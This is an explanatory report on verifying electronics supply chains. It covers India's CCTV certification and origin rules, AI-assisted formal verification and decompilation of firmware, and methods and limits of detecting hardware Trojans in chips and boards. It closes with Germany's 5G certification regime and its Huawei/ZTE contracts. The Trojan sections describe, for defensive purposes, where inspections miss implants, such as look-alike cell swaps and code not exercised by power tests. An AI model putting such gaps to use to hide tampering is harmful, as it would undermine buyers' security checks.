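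The testing itself burdened companies from many countries. Heise online notes that it also affected Motorola and Bosch. StratNews Global's *India's concerns over Chinese espionage jolt global surveillance industry* reports that camera makers complained about too few laboratories, slow factory inspections and officials' scrutiny of sensitive source code. A director at the South Korean company Hanwha warned the government that the industry would lose millions of dollars. If the rules consisted only of these tests, they would still be a real assurance regime, though a slow and unpopular one.

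However, the rules also bar cameras whose main chip or firmware comes from a country that shares a land border with India, such as China, according to The Daily Brief, a newsletter from the Indian broker Zerodha. A camera with a Chinese main chip would fail even if a laboratory found nothing wrong with the chip.

The rules have worked as a ban on the products that Chinese firms were selling. Chinese companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, held about a third of the market before April 2026, and certification has since "effectively blocked" them, according to Business Standard's *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (2026). By August, Indian manufacturers had certificates for more than 196 models, and camera makers had switched to chips from Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Singapore. Krishnan (2026), in *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing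 with the Other*, writes that India barred Chinese companies from selling these systems. It is less clear whether a Chinese-owned company could get certified with a Taiwanese chip and firmware written elsewhere. The test on origin probably does more to keep Chinese products out than the source code review does.

Certification rules also let through some products they are meant to stop, as bans do. In October 2026, *Amazon, Flipkart review CCTV camera listings on selling platforms in India* (Hindustan Times, 2026) covered a report that more than 700 of roughly 770 camera listings on the two shopping sites were for models missing from the official database of approved products. A month later, intelligence agencies warned about Chinese processors and firmware in cameras sold under Indian brands, according to Singh's *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In 'Made In India' CCTV Cameras*.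 An official quoted there wanted continuous network audits and checks of the hardware at sensitive sites, because a brand name or country-of-origin label might not reveal what is inside. Some of these cameras may have been installed before the new rules, so the warning doesn't show that the laboratories missed anything.

### How AI changes code review

Human reviewers usually have time to read only a fraction of the code, so evaluators read samples. AI has made two more thorough methods practical.

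Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Somebody first writes a specification, such as "this program never reads memory outside the area assigned to it". A mathematical model describes what each processor instruction does. The prover must then show that no permitted input can make the program break the rule, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A small, separate program checks every step of the proof, so nobody needs to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

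Formal verification used to be far too slow for ordinary products. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Proof-checking software can check them all, though they are too long for any human team to read.

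When a proof covers the compiled binary, the compiler can't add an error or a backdoor after the review. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working on binaries despite the longer proofs. Instead of rebuilding the product from source, a buyer would only have to confirm that the file in the update is the one the proof covers. The proof still stops applying when the maker changes the binary, but an AI system could attempt a new proof for each release, which would be too much work for any human team.

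In November 2026 researchers at Google applied the same idea to the code behind the Signal messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that the main security guarantees of Signal's encryption protocol hold in the unmodified machine code. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. A team of reviewers can read that many lines carefully. For a buyer this may be the most useful number in the project, since it shows how much human review remains.

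The second method is decompilation, which means reconstructing readable source code from a binary. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes a strict form that hobbyists use on old video games, in which they try to write source code that compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original program. AI agents are good at this because they can repeat the comparison without waiting for a person to judge the result. In one such project, agents rebuilt the source of a 2009 game until 83% of its functions matched the original byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

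Applying this to firmware would remove the problem that the British reviewers had. They could not connect the maker's source code to the product, whereas a reviewer who decompiles works from the product itself. Each function that matches therefore corresponds to the shipped code, and the maker doesn't have to cooperate. Models are quickly getting better at analysing binaries without source. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges in SRE-Bench on its first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Firmware for obscure chips is also becoming readable. In *No Spec, No Problem*, Aznarez and Borgogno used AI to help work out the instruction set of an undocumented processor, which allowed them to analyse its firmware.

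However, an exact match requires the original compiler and settings, which a maker may keep secret. Some devices encrypt their firmware, so a reviewer may not be able to extract it. A backdoor could be in the functions that don't match yet, and even in a complete reconstruction, a reviewer would have to recognise it without the original programmers' comments. Attackers can also use the same tools to look for accidental flaws. Still, refusing to share source code now does much less to stop a determined buyer from finding out what a maker's firmware does.

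### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the property someone chose to specify. Suppose Claude proves that a management controller's firmware never crashes from a memory error. The firmware might still accept a secret password or send copies of its logs to an address abroad, since a program can do both without misusing memory. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. If the maker writes the specification, it has much the same freedom as a maker that writes its own security target. A cautious buyer would write the specification itself, or at least have its own experts read it.

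The assumptions can be quite restrictive. For example, Anthropic's proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Leip quotes, that most people run these libraries on other types of processor. Leip's proof is for the more common x86 processors, but it assumes one specific processor and no interference from outside the program. It also doesn't rule out a crash during startup. Firmware that handles many tasks at once and reacts to signals from other chips would be much harder to cover than these programs.

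Errors can also enter from a layer beneath the verified code. In a hostile critique of the company behind a formally verified cryptographic library, Symbolic Software (2026) describes a bug in a supporting component that made the library produce wrong outputs. Symbolic Software agrees that the company was technically accurate in placing the fault in the layer underneath, but users still got corrupted results.

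These proofs assume that the lowest layer, the physical hardware, works as specified. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove what Signal's code does on a mathematical model of an Arm processor. If a real processor contained a hidden circuit that switched off memory protection when it received a certain number, the proof would still be correct, but the phone would behave differently from the model.

A chip designer could give reviewers its circuit descriptions to read or prove things about. The reviewers would still need to check that the delivered chip matches those descriptions, which is harder than checking that a binary matches its source code. A reviewer can compile a program in minutes and compare the files, but nobody can manufacture a second AI processor to check the first. Reading the design also can't reveal changes made later, in a factory or in transit. Someone has to examine the chip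 itself to find out whether it matches its design.

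## Can testing find a hidden change in a chip or circuit board?

Inspectors can find some hidden changes, but they nearly always need a trusted reference to compare the hardware with. The reference could be the design file sent to the factory or a "golden sample", a unit that everyone accepts as genuine. Buyers often have neither. Nvidia, for example, doesn't give its customers the layout of its processors. A customer who suspects the factory also learns little by comparing two chips made there, since both may contain the same change.

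Researchers call an implant in a chip or board a hardware Trojan. The main ways to look for one differ in what they need to compare the unit against and in whether the unit still works afterwards.

| Method | What inspectors look at | What they compare it with | Unit still usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests | A chip's outputs for chosen inputs | The specification | Yes |
| Optical inspection | The surface of a board | The board's design file or a golden sample | Yes |
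| X-ray inspection | Hidden joints and wiring in boards and packages | The design file or a golden sample | Yes |
| Side-channel comparison | Power use and other physical signals | Measurements from genuine units | Yes |
| Layer-by-layer imaging | The circuit itself, under an electron microscope | The chip's design file or images of a golden sample | No |

### Electrical tests

Factories already test every chip electrically. A machine sends chosen inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with the expected ones, which exposes broken transistors and bad connections. But a Trojan can be designed to leave the chip's behaviour unchanged until some rare condition occurs, and nobody can try every condition. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, so a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

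Electrical tests are better at catching crude counterfeits, such as a slow chip labelled as a faster one, than at catching changes that preserve a device's normal behaviour. Ordinary acceptance tests give "negligible protection" against such changes, according to Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*.

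### Boards and packages

Circuit boards are easier to check than chips because most of their parts are large enough to photograph. In automatic optical inspection, a camera takes pictures of the board and software picks out the components. According to *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026), this helps detect surface-level flaws. A photograph won't show anything between the board's layers or underneath a component, so inspectors also use X-ray tomography, which combines X-ray images from many angles into cross-sections of the board.

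Manufacturers mostly developed these techniques to find accidental defects. *ESRPCB* (2025), a paper on detecting tiny board defects, lists six common ones, including missing holes and short circuits. Software trained to recognise such faults may well pass a neatly soldered extra component, because nothing about it looks broken. To find tampering, inspectors have to compare the board with its design and parts list. Even then, they can miss a substitute chip that has the right size, label and position but contains a different circuit or firmware.

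The packages of AI processors are hard to inspect with X-rays. In these packages, an interposer, a thin slab of silicon, carries the wiring between the processor and its memory. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of an Nvidia Tesla P100, an accelerator from 2016, at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres. The scan showed the solder bumps but did not resolve the fine wiring layers in the interposer, and the transistors on the chip are far smaller than that wiring.

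Yahyaei and colleagues say a feature should be two to three times as large as the X-ray image's resolution for inspectors to interpret it reliably. This is harder on production lines, where the machine has to scan large packages quickly. In a simulation of those conditions, the resolution was about 7 micrometres. They want designers to space out a package's wiring and bumps to make X-ray inspection easier, which would help with future products but not with those buyers already own.

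### Comparing power use

A chip's power use varies slightly depending on which of its circuits are switching. Like heat and radio emissions, power use is a side channel, meaning a physical signal that reveals something about what a device is doing. Inspectors can run a fixed program on a chip, record its power use at least thousands of times a second, and compare the curve with curves from genuine units.

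Thummala and colleagues tried this on a small microcontroller. They trained a machine-learning model only on recordings of the genuine device, so they didn't have to predict what an attacker might do. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of genuine recordings, the model flagged 93.2% of recordings from a tampered version.

Results varied widely around that average, depending on the type of tampering. The model almost always detected an added delay, but it detected a change to one bit of the encrypted output only 53% of the time. It never detected a hidden command that the test program didn't run, because code that doesn't run during the test has no effect on the power curve. The researchers had expected this and included the command as a control.

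The trial was also easier than a real inspection because the researchers simulated the tampering by changing the firmware, not the circuit, and made every recording from one device in one session. Genuine chips of the same type differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. Across thousands of units, those differences could hide the effect of a small added circuit.

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes a way to look for added circuits even when they aren't running. Many newer processors consist of several small chips, called chiplets, which share a package and a power supply. In this method, one chiplet makes the supply voltage fluctuate at chosen frequencies and measures the response. An added circuit changes the supply's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) whether or not the circuit is active. On a multi-chip device with reconfigurable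 circuits, the researchers detected a Trojan and tampering with the interposer, the layer that connects the chiplets. The method needs a reference measurement from a genuine package, and the buyer has to trust the chiplet that does the measuring.

### Photographing the circuit

The most direct method, which destroys the chip, is to open it and compare its circuit with the design file. A chip's logic consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. The cells are in the lowest layer, beneath many layers of metal wiring. A laboratory grinds or etches away material to expose the layer it wants, then photographs it with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show details too small for a light microscope. Software joins the images and lines them up with the design file. To check the wiring as well, the laboratory must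 expose and photograph more layers.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran one of the few trials of this method whose images and design data are public. They used four chips made with progressively finer manufacturing processes: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and the original design files.

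*Detecting manipulations in microchips* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023) describes a test in which a red team altered chips' design files, because finished chips can't be rebuilt. The red team made ten changes to each chip's file. In four places it added a logic cell where the chip had only filler, and in six it swapped one logic cell for another. The blue team had to find every place where the chip and the file differed without knowing where to look, much as it would with a real Trojan.

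The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip with a computer-controlled mill and a chemical etch, then took several thousand images of the lowest layer. Its software looked for added cells by searching the filler areas for vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. It looked for swapped cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the design file.

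| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
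| Software time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It missed three swapped cells, all on the 28 nm chip, which had the finest features. The 517 false alarms amount to about 0.015% of the cells, few enough for people to check by eye. Dirt caused some of these false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, so the team expected a clean room and a microscope made for chip imaging to improve the results.

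Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout could be trusted and that any tampering would happen during manufacturing or transport. Their method would therefore miss a circuit added by an insider at the design company, because the chip would still match the design file. The red team also put its changes in random places, whereas a skilled attacker would choose places where they are hard to see.

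### Cells that look the same

The three misses may have happened because the images were too poor or because the cells were too alike. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell to cancel out the noise, then compared the exact positions of the vias.

This method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the first team had missed. On the 28 nm chip, it also reduced the false alarms for swapped cells from 343 to 91. But on the 65 nm chip, it misidentified bright blemishes as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms. The older method had raised only six there, so the researchers suggest using the two together.

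But catching all 24 of those swaps doesn't make the method reliable against an attacker who knows how it works. On all four chips, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same from the back. Five pairs on the 28 nm chip had identical via patterns, so a sharper image of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Imaging that reveals the silicon's chemical make-up might, but covering a whole chip that way would be expensive and difficult. The researchers expect the problem to get worse with finer processes. That is plausible, but they had only one 28 nm cell library to base it on, and current AI processors are made with processes several generations newer.

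Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the confusing cells. Excluding nine types of cell from a 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still put an excluded cell into the chip, but it would stand out because no permitted cell looks like it. Only the designer can take this precaution, and it must be done before manufacturing begins. A laboratory can't add it to a finished chip, though a large buyer could perhaps require it in the contract.

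### From a test chip to an AI processor

The main piece of silicon in a large AI processor measures roughly 800 mm². The blue team's microscope took 36 hours to cover less than 1 mm² of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to cover the AI processor, and a laboratory with 40 microscopes would need about a month. These estimates are for the lowest layer only, and smaller cells would require higher magnification and therefore more images.

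These figures are only a rough guide, because imaging time depends on the settings. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm, ranging from under a minute to more than 30 days depending on the magnification, the number of pixels and how long the beam rests on each one. The fast settings are of little use if the image is too blurred to distinguish the cells. Faster microscopes will help, but an 800 mm² processor has 800 times the area of a 1 mm² test chip.

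X-ray tomography can in principle show a chip's fine wiring without destroying it. Few buyers could check their servers this way because, as Dorschel and colleagues point out, imaging at that level of detail has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Because inspection is slow, designers have tried to make chips harder to tamper with. An extra circuit needs space for its cells and wires, so a tightly packed layout should leave an attacker fewer options.

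*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest that Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues organised to test this idea. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to protect the layouts of six encryption circuits. Three attackers then tried to add 36 different Trojans. Everyone used a free design kit that imitates a 7 nm process, which is much closer to the processes used for current AI chips than those in the microscope trial. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

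The defenders made the attackers' work considerably harder but did not fully protect any layout. With their most aggressive settings, the attackers fitted every Trojan into every protected layout, but most of the results broke manufacturing rules, so a factory might not have been able to produce them. After the attackers improved their tools following the contest, the number of results without violations rose from 1 to 18 out of 108 against the three best teams' layouts, according to Knechtel and colleagues. An attacker would have to repair the others by hand.

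The contest suggests that a buyer shouldn't accept a tightly packed layout as a substitute for inspection. But nobody manufactured these altered layouts, so the contest didn't test whether an inspector would have found the Trojans in real chips.

### How many units should a buyer inspect?

Thummala and colleagues estimate that thorough laboratory methods take days to weeks per device, which is why laboratories use them only on small samples. The fewer units the attacker altered, the less likely a sample is to include one.

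Suppose a company receives N servers and an attacker has altered k of them. The company picks n servers at random and inspects them perfectly. Each altered server has a probability of 1 − n/N of escaping inspection. All k escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

A company with 100,000 accelerators, at eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If it inspects 125 of them and an attacker altered only one, it has a 1% chance of finding the altered server. The chance of finding at least one is below 10% if ten were altered and about 72% if 125 were. For a 95% chance, the company would have to inspect about 300 servers if 125 were altered, and 11,875 if only one was.

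Sampling works against mass tampering but not against targeted tampering. A fab prints many chips with the same photomasks, so an altered mask changes them all in the same way, and a laboratory might need to examine only one. But a 1% sample is unlikely to catch someone who opens a single crate on its way to a chosen customer. To catch that attacker, the company has to check every server with methods that leave it working.

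Even the 72% is optimistic, because the formula assumes perfect inspection. The 125 servers would contain 1,000 accelerators, and at the blue team's pace, inspecting each one would take one microscope more than three years. Inspection would also destroy all of them, so the company could put into service only accelerators that nobody had opened. It could rely on the result for those only if they came from the same production run and nobody had tampered with them later.

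Examining several chips helps when a method misses a change by chance. Dust, for example, may hide a change in one chip but not in the next. If a method has a 50% chance of finding the change in each altered chip and the tries are independent, it has a 97% chance of finding it in at least one of five. But if the change is a swap between two cells that look identical, examining more chips won't help, because the method will miss the swap in every one.

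The company also has to choose the sample itself, preferably after delivery, because a dishonest supplier that knows which servers will go to the laboratory can leave those unaltered.

A quick test of every server could help the laboratory choose which ones to examine. If a power-use test worked as well on whole servers as it did on the microcontroller, flagging 93% of altered units and 1% of genuine ones, it would flag about 125 genuine servers out of 12,500. If the attacker had altered one server, the test would flag it 93% of the time, whereas a random sample of about 125 servers would include it 1% of the time.

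The false-alarm rate would have to apply to the whole server. If the company tested 100 chips in each server separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each chip, it would flag about 63% of genuine servers, more than the laboratory could examine. If the attacker's circuit never runs during the test, the flagged servers are effectively a random sample, and the chance of finding the altered one falls back to about 1%.

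## What happened when Germany relied on certification?

Germany's plan for its 5G networks combined laboratory tests of whole products with written promises from manufacturers and a ministry's power to step in. It didn't depend on examining hardware with microscopes or X-rays. In January 2023 a federal agency certified a Chinese base station. About six weeks later a federal ministry took the first step towards an agreement to remove other Chinese equipment. The two decisions didn't contradict each other, because they concerned different equipment and different questions.

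A mobile network's core consists of the central computers that identify subscribers and route their calls and data. The access network is the base stations and antennas that phones connect to, and the transport network links these to the core. Operators control all three through management systems, software that can configure many base stations at once.

### No plan to exclude anyone

The dispute began in summer 2018, when Australia excluded Chinese suppliers from its 5G networks. Within weeks, Huawei's representatives in Berlin asked the German government to assure them that it would not consider doing the same, according to Rühlig's 2025 study for the French think tank Ifri, *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited*. A ministry official told Rühlig that the operators had described Huawei as a reliable partner, so officials saw no reason to consider a ban. In October the government told the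 Green Party in parliament that there was no legal basis for excluding a particular supplier from 5G, even partially, and it did not plan to create one.

In March 2019 the German government issued a list of technical requirements for operators. They were to monitor their traffic for anomalies, buy from more than one manufacturer and use security-related components only if BSI, the federal security office, had certified them. They were also to use only "trustworthy" suppliers, meaning those whose compliance with German rules on security, secrecy and data protection was assured. The trade publication Converge Digest pointed out that the list did not ban Huawei or any other Chinese vendor. Rühlig notes that none of the requirements was legally binding.

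In August 2020 Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020), published a draft catalogue of security requirements and began consulting on a list of critical functions. The list later determined which equipment the law covered, and the argument in 2026 is largely about what it should include.

### The German camps

By then the dispute had divided most political parties. The three large operators (Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica), BSI's management, the Chancellery and the transport and digital infrastructure ministry wanted to keep Huawei in the networks. The Foreign Office, the intelligence agencies and politicians from almost every party were sceptical. Only the Greens consistently called for drastic cuts or a ban.

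Arne Schönbohm, then president of the BSI, argued in 2019 that it was irrelevant for risk management whether a component came from China, South Korea or Sweden. On this view, a buyer should judge the component and limit the damage it could do. The idea still has supporters in the electronics press, such as Bork (2026), who argues in *Cybersicherheit als Instrument der Handelspolitik* that origin alone reveals little about how vulnerable hardware is. Schönbohm also argued that if buyers chose suppliers by political trust alone, they would destroy the international division of labour on which prosperity depends.

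The operators made a more practical case. Vodafone's German chief executive warned that excluding Huawei could delay 5G by up to five years, and Deutsche Telekom spoke of "Armageddon". Rühlig finds Telekom's warning remarkable because its American subsidiary built its 5G network without any Huawei equipment. The subsidiary's network is good evidence that 5G can be built without Huawei, but weaker evidence against the complaint about delay, because the subsidiary did not first have to replace Huawei equipment in a working network.

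The sceptics were concerned less with individual products than with their suppliers. The vice-president of Germany's domestic intelligence agency warned against working with companies that could come under strong influence from the Chinese party-state. Norbert Röttgen, a former chairman of parliament's foreign affairs committee, recalled that Germany had depended on China for face masks during the pandemic, and he did not want it to depend on China for communications too. Schönbohm was talking about components, so he and Röttgen could both be right.

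Telekom seems to have privately worried that American sanctions could cut Huawei off from the US technology in its products. It signed a confidential contract with Huawei to stockpile parts in European warehouses in case that happened. This threat came from Washington rather than Beijing, but it was still a risk of losing supply that no certificate would have prevented. Meanwhile, the federal government, which owned about 30% of Telekom, was saying it saw no need for a law on excluding suppliers.

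### The four parts of the 2021 law

In 2021 parliament passed a compromise, a revised IT Security Act that applied only to critical components. The German government explained the term in an answer that the European Commission (2024) circulated. A critical component is an IT product that is used in critical infrastructure and whose disruption could cause a serious failure or endanger the public. A law must also designate either the product or a function it performs as critical. For mobile networks, the critical functions were those on the Bundesnetzagentur's list.

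Section 9b of the BSI Act and section 165(4) of the Telecommunications Act then set four conditions.

| Condition | Who had to act | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | The operator | Telling the interior ministry about a new critical component before its first use |
| Guarantee declaration | The manufacturer | Vouching for its own trustworthiness |
| Certification | A recognised certification body | Confirming that the component met technical requirements |
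| Power to prohibit | The interior ministry | Stopping a use that would probably harm public order or security |

After receiving a notice, the ministry had two months to object, and the operator had to wait. The ministry could take into account whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer. The law therefore contained a form of vendor ban from the start, but officials had to apply it case by case.

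Every manufacturer, wherever it was based, had to sign the guarantee declaration and explain in it how it made sure that the component had no technical properties suited to misuse, in particular for sabotage, espionage or terrorism. If the declaration turned out to be false, the authorities could impose sanctions and exclude the manufacturer. But the declaration did not help them detect a lie, because a manufacturer that had hidden something would sign as readily as an honest one. Even an honest manufacturer could not rule out a later order from its home government.

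It was also unclear how much a manufacturer had to promise. The Commission asked which minimum requirements the interior ministry could set for these declarations under a planned successor to section 9b. The German government replied that the requirements belonged to the review of each case and were "not explicitly definable". This kept the ministry flexible, but a manufacturer could not know in advance which safeguards would be enough.

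BSI published a technical guideline, TR-03163, that lists the certification schemes accepted for each kind of component. For core network components, the accepted scheme is BSI's version of NESAS.

The law firm Heuking's *Update Data Protection No. 104* explains that an operator could use a critical component only if it had a certificate, regardless of the ministry's view. But a certificate did not oblige the ministry to approve the component. The Green politician Konstantin von Notz complained that the coalition had postponed the decision on Huawei until after the next election. He was right about Huawei, but the law did establish that passing a technical test would not be enough.

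### A certificate for ZTE

When BSI opened its certification programme in July 2022, Schönbohm promised a fast and reliable statement about the security of tested products, and both Huawei and its Swedish competitor Ericsson welcomed it, according to the website Basic Tutorials.

On 20 January 2023, BSI (2023) certified a 5G base station from ZTE. The certificate lists hardware version V9200, software version 21.2 and the development process that auditors had examined. The German company TÜV Informationstechnik did the laboratory testing. BSI describes this kind of base station as handling both users' data and the control signals exchanged with their phones.

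The dispute continued after many people thought certification had ended it. Rühlig cites German press reports that BSI had found no technical evidence of hidden backdoors in Huawei's components. Then, on 6 March 2023, the interior ministry asked the operators to list the critical Huawei and ZTE components in their 5G networks. It was investigating whether continued use of these components would probably harm public order or security, and it opened a separate case for each of the three large operators.

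By September the ministry was writing in an internal paper of "considerable structural dependencies on Huawei". It thought that banning all Huawei and ZTE components at once would fully answer the security concerns but would seriously disrupt the networks. A parliamentary question printed by the Deutscher Bundestag describes a plan from this period that stopped short of that:

- Operators would remove critical Chinese components from their core networks by January 2026.
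- They would cut the Chinese share of their access networks to 25% by October 2026.
- In the regions around Berlin and Cologne/Bonn, where many ministries and federal agencies are based, they would have to remove Chinese components entirely.
- Huawei and ZTE would have to let other companies' software control their base stations.

### The contracts of July 2024

The government settled for less, signing a contract with each of the three operators in July 2024, which closed the ministry's three cases. The contracts are secret, but the government summarised the main duties in its reply to a parliamentary question, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Verhinderung eines Datenabflusses über Telekommunikationskomponenten des Herstellers Huawei* (2026). The operators must stop using critical Huawei or ZTE components in their 5G core networks by the end of 2026.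 By the end of 2029, they must replace the critical functions of the two companies' 5G management systems in the access and transport networks with other manufacturers' products.

The contracts do not conflict with ZTE's certificate because they do not require anyone to remove the certified base station. An operator could replace ZTE's management software, keep the base station and comply fully. Even if the ministry had banned the base station as well, the certificate would still have been correct, since BSI had confirmed that one version of the product met technical requirements. The ministry would have been deciding whether Germany should depend on ZTE for the next version.

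The law also distinguished between selling a product and using it. The German government told the European Commission that a prohibition would apply only to the operator. The manufacturer could still sell the component and the operator could buy it, but the operator could not use it in critical infrastructure. The Commission had asked about this because an EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, forbids member states to block the sale of digital products that comply with it. Operators can therefore be barred from using a product in the network it was designed for, even if it is certified and legally on sale.

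### Was the deal symbolic?

The government presented the contracts as a decisive improvement in network security. Rühlig considers the deal largely symbolic, for several reasons.

The public core networks contained almost no equipment from high-risk suppliers when the operators signed. Only Telefónica still had some, which it had already planned to remove. The first deadline therefore cost the operators almost nothing. Companies' private 5G networks, whose cores contain a significant share of Huawei technology, are exempt.

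The second deadline affects only software. According to Rühlig, the dominant interpretation is that operators may keep the software that runs inside the base station, which gives whoever writes it considerable control. He also notes that the published terms mention only 5G, while the industry expects to introduce 6G from around 2030, just after the deadline. He expected Chinese equipment to make up about 60% of the access network until at least 2028, much the same share as before.

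This is persuasive about the hardware, but calling the contracts "symbolic" slightly understates their effect. They require the operators to keep Huawei out of the core, which the operators had already chosen to do, and so prevent a cheap offer from tempting them back. A management system can change the settings of many base stations at once, so replacing its critical functions removes one efficient way to disrupt a network. Huawei would still supply updates for the base stations. The contracts did very little to reduce dependence on Huawei, which was the ministry's main worry in 2023.

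Politics explains the gap between the earlier plan and the deal. The interior, economics and foreign ministries had wanted operators to replace all Chinese technology, at least at sensitive sites such as Berlin and military bases. The ministry for digital affairs and transport repeated Telekom's argument that this would take too long and cost too much, and the Chancellery sided with that ministry. The Chancellery mostly argued that operators might sue for compensation, but other ministries, including the justice ministry, did not share this fear. Rühlig suspects that the Chancellery was also worried about trade with China while Germany was still recovering from the loss of Russian gas.

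The interior minister, Nancy Faeser, defended the compromise by pointing to countries where, she said, a tougher approach had seriously affected mobile coverage. Rühlig replies that several EU states sharply reduced their Chinese equipment without such problems, though he concedes that they did so while building their 5G networks, when operators were replacing equipment anyway. Germany did not act then, which made every later option more disruptive. Rühlig adds that the contracts may have weakened the government's position, because operators can now cite them in court if it tightens the rules.

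### German law in 2026

Parliament has since replaced section 9b with section 41 of the BSI Act. Under the new rules, described in the government's reply of 24 March 2026, the interior ministry can still prohibit a critical component if its use would probably harm public order or security. To prohibit equipment already in use, it previously needed the agreement of the Foreign Office and of the ministry for digital affairs and transport, which had opposed stricter measures in 2024. It now only has to consult the Foreign Office and the ministry responsible for the sector.

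Under the same reform, section 41 applies only to critical components, which are now the products that a government regulation names as such. In March 2026 no such regulation existed. Read literally, the law gave the ministry a stronger power to prohibit, but there were no products it could prohibit. The Bundesnetzagentur's old list stays in force until a regulation for the sector replaces it, and officials may regard it as a stopgap, but the government did not say whether the list was enough to support a prohibition under section 41.

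Parliament also dropped the requirement that operators notify the ministry before installing a new critical component. This saves paperwork on both sides, but the ministry now has to find out about new components some other way. Its information does not seem to be good. In June 2026, *Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen* (2026), a news report on another parliamentary question, said that the government had no comprehensive picture of which Chinese components were installed where in Germany's critical infrastructure.

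Certification, the part of the 2021 law that should have produced technical evidence, was the slowest to take effect. The duty to use only certified critical components starts up to 24 months after certification under TR-03163 first becomes possible for the product, and never before 1 January 2026. If BSI first accepted applications for a type of router in June 2025, an operator might not need a certified one until the end of June 2027. German operators launched 5G in 2019 and built much of their networks before BSI had a certification programme. They built nearly all the rest before certification became mandatory.

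Software updates are the other weak point. Under section 9b, operators sometimes had to notify the ministry of an update as if it were a new component. They no longer have to, and the Telecommunications Act's rule on certification does not mention updates. According to the government, whether an update needs certification has to be decided case by case, taking the certification scheme's rules into account. A base station could therefore have a valid certificate for its original software while legally running a different version.

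Stricter rules would add to the industry's complaints about the procedure. In July 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) called for lean, transparent and fast certification that recognises international standards. Huawei belongs to Bitkom and co-leads its working group on communication technologies, but the request is still reasonable because slow approval could delay urgent security fixes.

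### Are base stations critical?

The list of critical functions covers the core, the management systems, and some functions in the access and transport networks. According to Rühlig, it does not treat the 5G base station (gNodeB) as critical. This is why the 2024 contracts could leave most of Huawei's equipment in place.

The Bundesnetzagentur wants to change this. On 3 November 2025 it published a new draft catalogue of security requirements, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported. In January 2026 the internet industry association eco objected that the draft would classify every component of a base station as critical. In its response, *Stellungnahme zu dem von der BNetzA vorgelegten Entwurfs des Katalogs von Sicherheitsanforderungen* (2026), eco argued that no change in the technology justifies this, and that a base station performs only limited functions, such as managing radio resources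 and processing signals.

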